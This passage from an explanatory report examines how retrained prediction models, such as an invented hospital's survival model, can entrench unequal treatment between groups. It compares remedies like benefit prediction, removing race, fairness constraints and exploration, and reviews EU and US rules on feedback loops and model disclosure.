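Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice, but volunteers are rarely typical. If members of group B distrust the hospital and don't volunteer, the retrained model will be least reliable for them. Randomising whole hospitals gives everyone at the same hospital the same care, but care then differs between hospitals. Chislett and colleagues conclude that every option, including never updating the model and updating it on data it has already influenced, breaks some ethical principle. They also warn that holding people out without asking them could damage trust in the health service, and call for more research on what patients think.

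## Changing the target, the decision rule or the retraining

Suppose the invented hospital has established that treatment raises survival by 40 percentage points in both groups. It can break the feedback loop in several places or stop predicting altogether.

| What the hospital changes | Link it cuts | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target: predict survival with treatment, or treatment benefit | Past treatment rates no longer shape the prediction | Treated and untreated patients of every kind | Doctors chose patients for unrecorded reasons, or a small group's estimate is mostly noise |
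| The inputs: remove race or other variables | The model cannot attach a group's past care directly to its members | Little beyond refitting the model | Stand-ins such as district carry the same information, or a group's real risk disappears from view |
| The rule: add a fairness constraint or some exploration | A low score no longer settles who goes without | A forecast of what being selected does to people | Selection harms some of the people it was meant to help |
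| The retraining: reweight the data or freeze the model | New outcomes have less influence on the next model | A record of which outcomes the model influenced | The first model's mistake survives, and medicine moves on |
| No individual prediction | There is no score to act on | A fair alternative, such as a lottery | Staff return to their old habits, or the people who would gain most miss out |

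### Predicting what treatment would do

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 treatment places for its 2,000 patients. If it ranks patients by predicted survival, group A gets every place, because its predicted rate is 52 percent and group B's is 32 percent. Then 600 patients survive in group A and 200 in group B. If the hospital gives each group 500 places instead, 400 survive in each. Both methods leave 800 survivors, so ranking by predicted survival saves no extra lives, and it leaves group B's survival rate 40 points below group A's.

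A model of treatment benefit predicts the same 40-point gain for everyone, so everyone ties and a lottery is as good as any other way to fill the places. This target also breaks the feedback loop. Predicted survival rises and falls with the share of a group that doctors treat, but the benefit is 40 points whether they treat 80 percent or 30 percent, so the feedback factor from the retraining example is zero. Any bias that doctors would show regardless of the model remains.

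The choice is harder when the groups really do benefit differently from treatment. Suppose 50 percent of treated patients in group B survive instead of 60, so treatment raises that group's survival rate by only 30 percentage points.

| Places for A and B | Survivors in A | Survivors in B | All survivors | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 0 | 600 | 200 | 800 | 40 |
| 500 and 500 | 400 | 350 | 750 | 5 |
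| 429 and 571 | 371 | 371 | 743 | 0 |

Closing the first 35 points of the gap now means 50 more deaths, and closing the rest means about seven more. Choosing a target can't settle whether equality is worth those deaths. But if 70 percent of treated patients in group B survived, giving that group all the places would leave 900 survivors, 100 more than ranking by predicted survival.

Before accepting such a trade, the hospital should ask whether group is the right basis for comparing patients. Suppose half the patients in each group have a form of the illness in which treatment adds 60 points, and the other half have a form in which it adds 20. Treating the patients with the first form in both groups leaves 1,000 survivors and no gap. When two groups differ in average benefit, the reason may be that a clinical feature like this is more common in one of them.

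*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) gives the general version of this remedy. Its model estimates the chance of an outcome for each person under each possible decision, so someone can choose the objective later without retraining the model. The objective matters because forecasting an outcome and improving it can require opposite decisions. The invented hospital's forecasts, for example, would be most accurate if it treated nobody.

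Kim and Perdomo prove that one fairly simple model can support near-optimal decisions for a collection of objectives, even if the true relationship between people, decisions and outcomes is very complicated. Their learning method needs data from randomly assigned decisions, and it assumes that decisions change outcomes but not who turns up. A hospital without such data has to use the weighting methods described earlier, which rely on untestable assumptions.

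The other weakness is that the estimates can be noisy. With 20 treated and 20 untreated patients from a small group, an estimated benefit of 40 points has a margin of error of about 28 points either way. Ranking groups by such estimates could deny treatment to a small group by chance.

### Whether to remove race

Removing the group variable seems easier than estimating benefit, and it closes the gap in the simplest version of the invented hospital. The model predicts 42 percent for every patient, so the hospital has to break the tie at random. If the hospital then adds each patient's district to improve accuracy, the AUC rises from 0.50 to 0.58, but patients from the northern district get all 1,000 places and the gap returns at 32 points.

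District helps predict survival here only because it helps predict who got treated, much as distance from a clinic can help predict cost but not illness. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, by Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel, traces the danger to variables that, among people whose other inputs are equal, track the label but not the outcome that matters, or track the two in opposite directions.

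When the label is sound, there can be a case for including race as a predictor. Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson (2024) found that family history, an important predictor of colorectal cancer, predicted it less well for Black participants than for white ones, plausibly because the information about their relatives was less complete. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race compensated for the poor data and raised their share of the high-risk group, which could lead to more of them being screened.

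How much this matters depends on how many decisions change. Coots and colleagues fitted two simple models of diabetes risk to data on about 18,000 Americans. Both used age and body mass index, and one also used race. The model without race was badly calibrated, underestimating risk for Asian people and overestimating it for white people. Yet at the recommended 1.5 percent threshold for a blood test, the two models led to the same recommendation for 94 percent of people. Most of the others were close to the threshold, where a test does about as much good as harm, so including race improved the overall benefit of screening by only 0.2 percent. Coots and colleagues leave open whether this gain is worth the risk of stigma or of encouraging doctors to think of race as biological.

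Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, report what 14 experts agreed on after five rounds of discussion. They distinguish two uses of a prediction. When a patient and doctor are considering a biopsy, an error in either direction can hurt the patient, so accuracy comes first. Using race as a predictor may then be justified if its effect is statistically robust, large enough to matter clinically, and beyond what other available information explains. When a hospital is rationing treatment, each patient wants the score that gets them treated, and even the most accurate model doesn't determine which distribution is fair. The panel generally objected to using race in rationing and would limit it to cases where omitting it would harm people of colour.

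For survival predictions, the result of that last test depends on the decision rule. If high risk brings help, a model that omits race may send too little help to a group at higher risk. If high risk is taken to mean that treatment is futile, including race can take treatment away from the same group. Under either rule, if past care shaped the label, the race term passes on the effect of that care. The examiner therefore has to check the label before deciding whether the model should include race.

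### What happened after medicine removed race

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. The birth calculator and the kidney equation are two of the better-studied cases, and their results differ.

The calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean stopped using race and ethnicity in 2021. The NYC Health Department cites a study of 302 women by Faulkner and colleagues. Among those who gave birth vaginally, the calculation with race would have given an unfavourable score to 43.9 percent of Black women and 44.6 percent of Hispanic women. Without race, the figures were 12.1 and 9.5 percent. Many women's scores would therefore have changed, but these figures do not show that the new calculator is more accurate overall, because any calculator that gives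 higher scores looks better when only successful vaginal births are counted.

*Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity* (Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens, 2025) found little change in births across the United States after the revision. Rates of attempted and successful vaginal birth were between 0.99 and 1.04 times what they would have been without it, overall and in each of the four largest racial and ethnic groups, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. Attempts still succeeded less often for Black women (67.0 percent) than for white women (77.2 percent).

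*Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean Attempts* (Foley, Blee and colleagues, 2025) found that attempts in one health system rose by about 12 percentage points among both Black and white women after the change. The rate went from 46.7 to 59.0 percent for Black women and from 27.9 to 40.0 percent for white women. Because the increases were nearly equal, something other than the race term probably raised both.

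The national result fits Biggs's point that changing a belief does not always change the outcome. Perhaps few doctors relied on the calculator, or they kept giving the same advice without it. The label also stayed the same, so the new calculator can still pick up some of obstetricians' habits through other variables.

The kidney equation affected a decision more directly. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and in the United States a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20 or below. Older equations raised the estimate for Black patients by up to 21 percent. With a 16 percent increase, a Black patient who would otherwise have scored 18 scored 20.9 and could not yet start building up waiting time. The national transplant network required an equation that did not use race from July 2022. From January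 2023, it also required transplant centres to find Black candidates whom the older equations had delayed and apply to restore their lost waiting time.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 candidates before and after the second step, according to HealthDay (2026). By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, a large amount given that the average wait is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others. Rates then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month in both groups, so the decline does not suggest that Black candidates were losing their gain relative to others. A kidney specialist quoted in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* describes the rise as repaying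 a historical debt and says that getting onto the list remains the main barrier.

This study measured the effect of restoring waiting time, but there is less evidence on the equation itself. The network's monitoring report, OPTN (2024), found that a Black candidate's chance of a transplant within a year of joining the list rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years. Deaths on the waiting list fell for Black candidates and every other group, so other things were changing too.

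Restoring time required old blood tests, and unequal care had left gaps in those records. A remedy that depends on records tends to miss the people whom doctors tested least. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) followed 274 Black patients at a Chicago hospital whom the network had identified as candidates for extra time. Only 109 received any. The centre could find no qualifying result for another 104. Some of them had presumably been tested elsewhere, and others may have learned of their disease only when they needed emergency dialysis. Nationally, 32 percent of Black candidates' listings gained time in the first year, according to CU Anschutz.

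Coots and colleagues dispute the premise, saying that the old equations were largely accurate for Black and other patients alike. They say race-free estimates tend to make Black patients look sicker than they are, which could lead to overtreatment. If policymakers want more equal access to kidneys, Coots and colleagues think they should make that choice openly rather than build it into a measurement. Obayemi and colleagues say the old adjustment rested on a misconception about muscle mass and systematically overestimated Black patients' kidney function. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, narrows the disagreement, because a race-free equation that includes it is approximately calibrated for Black and other patients. The option of improving the measurement is missing from most arguments about the race term.

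A hospital that removes race from its model still needs race in its records so that someone can check whether the change helped. Medicare officials stopped collecting some race and ethnicity information in July 2025. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that dropping race and ethnicity from Medicare's mortality calculations could make thousands of dialysis centres appear better or worse even if their care doesn't change.

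### Fairness constraints and delayed harm

A hospital can keep its model and constrain the decisions instead, for instance by requiring equal treatment rates across groups. This works in the invented hospital because both groups benefit equally. Coots and colleagues show that it can harm patients when need differs between groups. At a 2 percent risk threshold for lung cancer screening, 74 percent of the Black participants in a large trial would qualify, compared with 62 percent of white participants and about 35 percent of Asian and Hispanic participants. To screen 62 percent of each group, a clinic would have to raise the threshold to about 2.6 percent for Black people and lower it to 1.2 percent for Asian and Hispanic people. It would then refuse some Black people who would benefit from a scan, and scan some Asian and Hispanic people for whom the biopsies and worry outweigh the benefit.

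This argument holds only if the risk estimates are right and benefit equals harm at 2 percent. If undertesting had lowered one group's estimated risk, a lower threshold for that group could correct for that.

Other harm takes time to appear. Lydia Liu and colleagues showed in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) that a fairness constraint on lending can hurt the group it favours, because a loan can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal. Suppose repaying raises a credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. The expected change for someone who gets a loan is

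75 × chance of repaying − 150 × chance of defaulting

which is positive only if the chance of repaying is above two thirds. A constraint that extends lending from people with an 80 percent chance to people with a 70 percent chance raises scores on average. Extending it to people with a 60 percent chance lowers them by 15 points each, and the group ends up with more loans and worse credit.

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) start from the same lending model but focus on the lender. Before deployment, a fairer policy nearly always costs the lender something. They ask when that cost reverses once the lender's decisions have changed the applicants.

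Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default loses 4, so the lender breaks even, on average, when an applicant has an 80 percent chance of repaying. If the applicant repays, their chance next time might be 85 percent, and the next loan would earn an average of 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time and lose nothing more. The expected later gain is therefore 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. A lender that maximises immediate profit has no reason to lend to someone whose chance of repaying is just below 80 percent, so it misses most of these gains. A somewhat fairer policy captures them by lending to more of the disadvantaged group.

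Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version. It covers policies that minimise

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

where λ is the weight on fairness. If accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves that person, on average, cheaper for the lender than refusing would, then every λ below some positive level is a mistake. A larger λ would have left both the lender's later loss and later unfairness no worse, and at least one of them better. This holds when unfairness means the burden on the worse-off group, because reducing that burden never requires refusing anyone else. When unfairness means the difference between the groups, the lender may also turn away people from the better-off group. The gain on one group then has to exceed the loss on the other, and the policy must not overshoot and reverse the gap.

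In simulations with American credit scores for Black and white consumers, small fairness weights were a mistake for a lender that bears no cost for the people it refuses. The advantageous weight was larger when repayment raised scores more relative to how much default lowered them.

The result is compatible with Liu's, because a lender can gain from loans that leave borrowers worse off. If we change the example so that a default costs the lender only as much as a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even on borrowers with a 50 percent chance of repaying, and it still profits later from those who repay. But these borrowers lose an average of 37.5 points of credit score. If the lender instead measures its losses by wrong predictions, it can even benefit from defaults, since people with ruined credit are easier to classify. The invented hospital's AUC rose for much the same reason when group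 B went untreated.

Valdrighi and colleagues suggest how the model would apply to medicine, assuming that an effective treatment improves a patient's prognosis, an ineffective one leaves it unchanged, and refusing treatment lets it deteriorate. Treating someone is then never worse for them than refusing, so Liu's delayed harm can't occur. Serious side effects would make it possible again. The model also doesn't limit how many people the decision-maker can accept, so a hospital with 1,000 places couldn't use it directly.

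### Giving uncertain candidates a chance

A decision rule can also be designed to collect new information. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tried this with job applications in *Hiring as Exploration*. Conventional screening software ranks applicants by their estimated chance of success. Their software adds a bonus for uncertainty, so the firm interviews some people because it knows little about applicants like them.

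Suppose a firm has interviewed 1,000 applicants of a familiar kind and hired 10 percent. It has also interviewed 20 of an unfamiliar kind and hired one, or 5 percent. A conventional ranking puts the familiar kind first. A firm that explores instead ranks each kind by the upper end of a rough 95 percent range for its hiring rate. That is about 12 percent for the familiar kind and 15 percent for the unfamiliar kind, so the firm interviews more of the unfamiliar kind. If their hiring rate is still 5 percent after 400 interviews, the upper end has fallen to about 7 percent and the firm stops favoring them.

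Li and colleagues used a large American company's records of applications for professional jobs to estimate how their method would change who got interviews. They estimated that it would raise the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees from 10 to 23 percent, while conventional models would cut it to 5 percent or less. Both approaches selected people whom the firm was more likely to hire than the applicants its recruiters had picked. These are estimates from past data, and the label is whether the firm hired someone. That decision depends on the firm's interviewers, so exploration will learn any bias the interviewers have.

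Exploration would send treatment to group B only if the model predicts survival with treatment. After a few years under the 40 percent rule, the invented hospital has thousands of records of group B's survival, and the rate is 20 percent with very little uncertainty. A bonus for uncertainty about survival would therefore change nothing. The hospital is uncertain only about survival with treatment, for which it has no recent cases in group B. In medicine, exploration also raises the ethical questions of any lottery, since some patients get a place partly so that doctors can learn from the result.

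### Retraining in a different way

Developers can also account for fairness each time they retrain a model. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) show why this might be necessary in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*. In their example, an online service predicts one number for all users. The right number is 1 for group a, which makes up 70 percent of users, and 0 for group b. The best single prediction is 0.7, which gives group a a squared error of 0.09 and group b a squared error of 0.49. Users leave when errors are high, so group a's share grows to 74 percent. Retraining then moves the prediction closer to 1, and eventually all of group b leaves, after which the model is stable and perfectly accurate for the remaining users.

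Standard remedies can make retraining unstable. One common method prepares for the worst plausible mix of groups. In another of Jin and colleagues' examples, it makes the prediction jump between 0.2 and −0.2 forever, because each correction creates the opposite imbalance. Penalising differences between the groups' errors can also break the mathematical conditions under which retraining settles. They propose to minimise

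average loss + ρ × average over the groups of (group's loss)²

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty and larger groups count for more in the average. Squaring makes a badly served group matter more without creating the same instability. They also propose a reweighting method that uses each group's error from the previous round.

Retraining then converges if

ε × (1 + β̃ ÷ γ) < 1

where ε and γ are the sensitivity and convexity from before, and β̃ is the old smoothness β multiplied by 1 + 2ρ × (the largest possible loss). A stronger penalty therefore tolerates less feedback. With ε = 0.2 and β = γ = 1, the left side is 0.4 without a penalty. It is 0.8 if ρ times the largest loss is 1, and 1.2 if that product is 2, where the guarantee no longer applies.

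In tests on synthetic data, credit records and images of digits, all with simulated feedback, the new methods reduced the difference in error between groups. But they do not always prevent a group from disappearing. In the example of the departing users, setting ρ = 5 lowers the first prediction from 0.70 to about 0.59. Group a then gains 1.7 points of share instead of 4, so group b still disappears, but more slowly.

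These methods have a more basic problem at the invented hospital, because they equalise prediction error. When everyone in group A gets treatment and nobody in group B does, the best possible forecast has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in group A and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in group B, so the penalty would treat group A as the disadvantaged group. Because the hospital's model can fit each group separately, it would still predict 60 percent for group A and 20 percent for group B whatever the weights.

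Giving less weight to outcomes that the model influenced, as Prince and colleagues suggested for futility predictions, at least targets the right part of the feedback loop. Suppose the hospital counts the first year after deployment half as much as the year before. Its prediction for group B is then 28 percent, between the old 32 and the new 20. This slows the decline, but even a weight of zero would only return the prediction to the first model's mistaken 32 percent.

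Freezing the model has the same limit, and whether it helps depends on how doctors respond to its predictions. In one version of the hospital, they respond gradually, with k = 1.

| | Frozen model: final survival gap | Retrained every year: final survival gap |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own bias lasts | 28 points | 33 points |
| Doctors' own bias has ended | 8 points | 0 points |

If the bias lasts, freezing the model stops it from learning about the extra harm it causes, but if the bias has ended, freezing preserves an inequality that retraining would have removed. Under the strict 40 percent rule, freezing makes no difference, because the old and new predictions deny treatment to the same people. A frozen model's predictions also continue to reflect the treatments of the year it was built. Freezing is a reasonable emergency measure while the hospital collects better data.

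### Using no prediction at all

If every repair has such conditions, perhaps the hospital should not predict at all. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, makes the general case against using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them on that basis. It identifies seven recurring flaws and argues that they undermine the usual justification, which is that the predictions are accurate. Several of these flaws have appeared in this account: an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, the label may differ from the real goal, and performance may differ between groups. The paper adds that people often have no practical way to contest a prediction about their future. It argues that developers must show that a system is legitimate, and that good accuracy figures are not enough to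 do so.

The invented hospital example supports them, because ranking by predicted survival did no more good there than choosing 1,000 names at random, even though it needed years of records and a fitted model.

The usual reply is that without the model, the hospital would go back to relying on its doctors, who were already undertreating group B, rather than choosing patients at random. If the doctors filled the 1,000 places in their old proportions, group A would get 727 and group B 273, and the survival gap would still be 18 points, less than half the gap under the model. Their unwritten habits would also be harder to inspect than a formula. Another reply is that in the trial of heart-tracing alerts, predictions brought patients more care and fewer of them died.

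The reply is a strong defence of prediction where the benefit of treatment varies between patients and the hospital can measure it. In the version with two forms of the illness, 800 patients survive under a lottery and 1,000 under a ranking by benefit. The reply is much weaker where a low score takes treatment away and nobody has estimated what the treatment would do, because the hospital could use a lottery instead and has no evidence that it would do worse.

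## What regulators and reporting standards require

The European Union and the United States both have laws that bear on feedback loops, but most of the European duties do not yet apply, and US regulators narrowed theirs during 2026. A useful test of each law is whether the invented hospital could comply with it and still keep its 40 percent rule, which adds 120 deaths a year in group B.

### The European clause on feedback loops

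The EU's AI Act of 2024 is unusual in explicitly addressing feedback loops. Article 15(4), in the copy published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence "input for future operations", and must mitigate any feedback loops that remain. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, and AI for other listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and emergency triage.

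The Act does not define "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether it covers a model that engineers refit every January. Its recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, favour a narrow reading. One describes these systems as automatically adapting how they work, and another refers to self-learning that lets a system change while in use. On that reading, a model that updates itself overnight is covered, but one that engineers periodically refit, test and reinstall is a series of fixed models, so it is not covered. The argument for a broader reading is that both kinds of model can create the same feedback loop. The invented hospital got stuck in the loop through yearly retraining, without any self-learning. No court has ruled on the question, because the duty does not apply yet. The narrow reading fits the wording better, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

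Even on the narrow reading, a developer who retrains a system legally needs a new assessment if the retraining makes a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or the system's purpose.

The clause has two other weak points. First, the Act defines input data as what a system uses to produce an output, and defines training data separately. The invented hospital's predictions change the label, which is whether a patient survives, but not the patient's age or blood results, so a lawyer could argue that they haven't influenced an "input". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) supports a looser reading, in which a feedback loop arises whenever outputs influence the distribution of the data. Second, the clause concerns "biased" outputs, and the hospital's retrained model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, so its outputs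 may not count as biased.

### The duty to examine the data

Article 10 is more useful to an examiner because it applies whether or not a system continues to learn. Developers must examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where outputs influence later inputs. They must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. A model refitted each year has a new training set each time, so developers cannot avoid this duty by retraining manually.

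Developers must also write down what they assume the data measure. Under this rule, the developers of the algorithm that used cost in place of illness would have had to state their assumption that cost reflects illness, which turned out to be wrong.

But Article 10 also requires data to be representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The invented hospital's survival column already meets that description. The article doesn't require developers to record who received treatment, so a developer who doesn't already suspect a problem could examine the data carefully and miss it.

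Checking for bias usually requires data on ethnicity or health, which EU law protects. Previously, the EU's AI Act gave only developers of high-risk systems a specific legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, adds Article 4a, which extends this basis to organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals, because their actions can also cause bias. The use must be exceptional and strictly necessary, and the old safeguards still apply. They include deleting the data once the bias is corrected, which could make it hard to track a disparity between groups through several rounds of retraining.

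### When the European duties start

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. According to the law firm CMS, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The first date applies to most of the non-medical settings this report covers, since National Law Review lists employment, credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone uses. An emergency triage tool can be both a listed use and a medical device. Under the Omnibus, such tools go through the medical device procedure, which suggests that the later date applies to them but doesn't confirm it.

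The EU attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit duties that overlap with product law, but only where that law gives equivalent protection. The Commission could therefore set aside the feedback-loop clause for medical devices only if it found an equivalent in device law.

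Systems already on the market when the duties begin remain exempt until their design changes significantly. Retraining a model with the same inputs and the same type of formula may not count as such a change, so a model installed in 2027 could be retrained several times before Article 10 applied to it.

Once the duties apply, developers must also monitor their systems after release. A recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy says this helps deal with risks from systems that continue to learn, and that developers should report serious incidents, including malfunctions that lead to death. Incident reporting would work for a device that gives the wrong dose. But in the invented hospital, the system had predicted a poor outcome for each patient in group B who dies, so no single death looks like a malfunction, and the harm is visible only in the group's totals.

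The Act comes closest to requiring a forecast of harm with the fundamental rights impact assessment. Before using a system, public bodies and some private ones must describe who it could hurt. This requirement covers only the uses the Act lists, so a hospital would not have to do an assessment for a survival model that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

### The American rule on decision tools

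Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every US hospital. Its regulations, set out in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), contain a provision on "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, so it would include both a paper triage score and a neural network.

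Hospitals must not discriminate through these tools. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet* says the provision is meant to balance the benefits of the technology against the risk of discrimination, not to discourage its use.

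The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, which are a poor guide to this kind of harm. If the invented hospital replaced the group variable with district, most of the survival gap would return, but the model would no longer use a listed characteristic. The general ban would still apply, but nothing would prompt the hospital to check the model. Many clinical models will still be covered by the duty because they use age, and once a tool is identified, the hospital must address any discrimination that its use causes, not just discrimination by age. But the regulation doesn't specify how to measure discrimination, so a hospital could compare AUCs between groups and call that a reasonable effort.

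It has also become less clear that the harm counts as discrimination. The doctors at the invented hospital follow the same rule for everyone and intend no harm to group B. Lawyers use the term disparate impact when a neutral rule burdens one group more. In July 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) removed liability for disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the main ban on racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS said the old provisions encouraged racial balancing and went beyond the statute, which prohibits intentional discrimination. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

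Patients cannot replace federal enforcement by suing under Title VI. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot enforce disparate-impact regulations made under that law, which left enforcement to federal agencies, as National Law Review explains. The new HHS rule took effect immediately and without public consultation, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

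Section 1557 has its own regulations, but it takes its grounds for racial discrimination and its enforcement procedures from Title VI. HHS's announcement did not mention decision tools, so it is unclear whether an unintended racial gap still violates the Section 1557 rule on those tools. The argument that an unintended gap violates the rule is stronger for disability, which is covered by a separate law whose regulations HHS left in place. In June 2026, after a court struck down the Section 1557 protections for gender identity, HHS had confirmed that it would keep enforcing those for race, national origin, age and disability.

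The regulations don't override stronger state laws. One such law, California's SB 1120, has been in force since January 2025 and covers health insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. The tool must consider the patient's own clinical circumstances and must not rely solely on data about a group. This requirement would help a patient in group B whose insurer refused treatment because of the group's record, but it doesn't govern a hospital's own rule. The law also requires periodic reviews for accuracy and reliability, which the invented hospital's retrained model would pass.

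### What software developers must disclose

To check a model it has bought, a hospital needs information from the developer. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health-record software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include the data behind the tool, its known risks, how well it performs and how it will be maintained and monitored. Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools.

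One of the 31 entries was for studies of how using the tool had affected outcomes such as deaths or length of stay. This was closer to the right question than anything in the AI Act, but a developer could mark the entry as unavailable, and the disclosure duty did not cover models that hospitals built themselves.

Both duties are about to end. ONC, the health-IT office within HHS, published its HTI-5 final rule in October 2026. The rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). ONC had proposed removing 34 (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). It abandoned many of the other proposed removals but still dropped the AI disclosures. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January (GAO, *Health Data,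 Technology, and Interoperability*).

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) justifies the rule as a whole by citing lower costs for developers, more competition and the administration's deregulation orders. When ONC proposed dropping the AI disclosures, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. That argument is weaker for an examiner, who needs to know what the label was and which inputs the model uses, though it may be fair for forms that few clinicians read. The same information helps hospitals identify tools that use race or age, which Section 1557 still requires.

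Hospitals can still ask for it in their contracts. Runquist offers sample clauses, and a simpler version of his approach for small hospitals, which have less bargaining power with software companies.

### Planned changes to a medical device

Some prediction models are medical devices under US law and need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Others don't, because Congress exempted some software that lets clinicians review the basis for a recommendation themselves. The exemption does not cover software that analyses images or signals such as heart tracings.

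The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, covers retraining. A developer can describe future changes in its original application and explain how it will collect data and retrain, test and install each new version. The developer also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including unintended bias. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application each time. This is meant to let devices improve while remaining safe and effective.

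How well this protects group B depends on the test in the plan. On records from the first year under the 40 percent rule, the invented hospital's retrained model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, while the old model is off by 8 and 12 points. The retrained model would therefore pass if the plan's test is whether a new version beats the old one on recent data. On records from before deployment, the old model is perfectly calibrated and the new one is off by 8 and 12 points, but a developer would probably dismiss that as the effect of out-of-date data. Interpreting either test requires knowing how treatment rates changed between the two periods.

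*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* argues that device regulation traditionally assumes a fixed product, and that approval before release is not enough for models that change clinical practice. The FDA's plans partly address this because they allow for change. The paper also recommends live audits, surveillance after release and requirements for periodic recalibration. Requiring recalibration could backfire, because recalibrating the invented hospital's model to its newest records made the 20 percent prediction for group B official.

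### What researchers have to report

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a clinical prediction model. Many journals expect authors to follow it, though it isn't law. Several items bear on biased labels. Researchers should report known health inequalities between groups, how well the model performs in important subgroups, and whether they assessed the outcome the same way in every group. An honest answer on that last point could expose undertesting. Researchers should also describe any treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them, "if relevant". This information is always relevant for a survival model that will guide treatment, but researchers can satisfy the item by stating that the analysis ignored treatment.

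The ICU paper criticises the checklist for not requiring researchers to report how predictions, and the treatments that follow, might affect the model's later performance and usefulness. In the checklist's defence, it covers studies that usually take place before anyone uses the model. A separate guideline, CONSORT-AI, covers randomised trials, where changes in patients' outcomes would appear. But a hospital can adopt a model based on a TRIPOD+AI paper without a trial. Researchers could at least state which decision the model is meant to guide, who received the treatment in the past, and what would happen to each group under the proposed rule.

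| Duty or standard | Accuracy | Comparison of groups | Changes in treatment and patients' outcomes | How the invented hospital could comply and keep its rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Only if outputs are "biased" | No | Refit the model by hand and show that it is calibrated in both groups |
| AI Act, Article 10 | No | Yes, in the data | Not by name | Show that the survival labels are complete and correct |
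| Section 1557 rule on decision tools | No measure named | No measure named | No measure named | Compare AUCs and record this as a reasonable effort |
| Health-IT disclosures, until HTI-5 takes effect | Yes | Yes | Studies of outcomes, if available | Buy a tool whose developer marks that entry as unavailable |
| FDA change plans | Yes | Yes, where the plan includes subgroups | Not as a standard test | Test each new version on the latest records |
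| TRIPOD+AI | Yes | Yes | Past treatments only | Publish before deployment and state that the analysis ignored treatment |

None of these duties specifically requires a hospital to report what share of each group it treated before and after adopting a model, but two are broad enough for an examiner to ask for those figures. Under Section 1557, a hospital that rations treatment by predicted survival could hardly show reasonable efforts without knowing whom it stopped treating. Under Article 10, a developer needs the same figures to properly examine whether a model's outputs have influenced later data.
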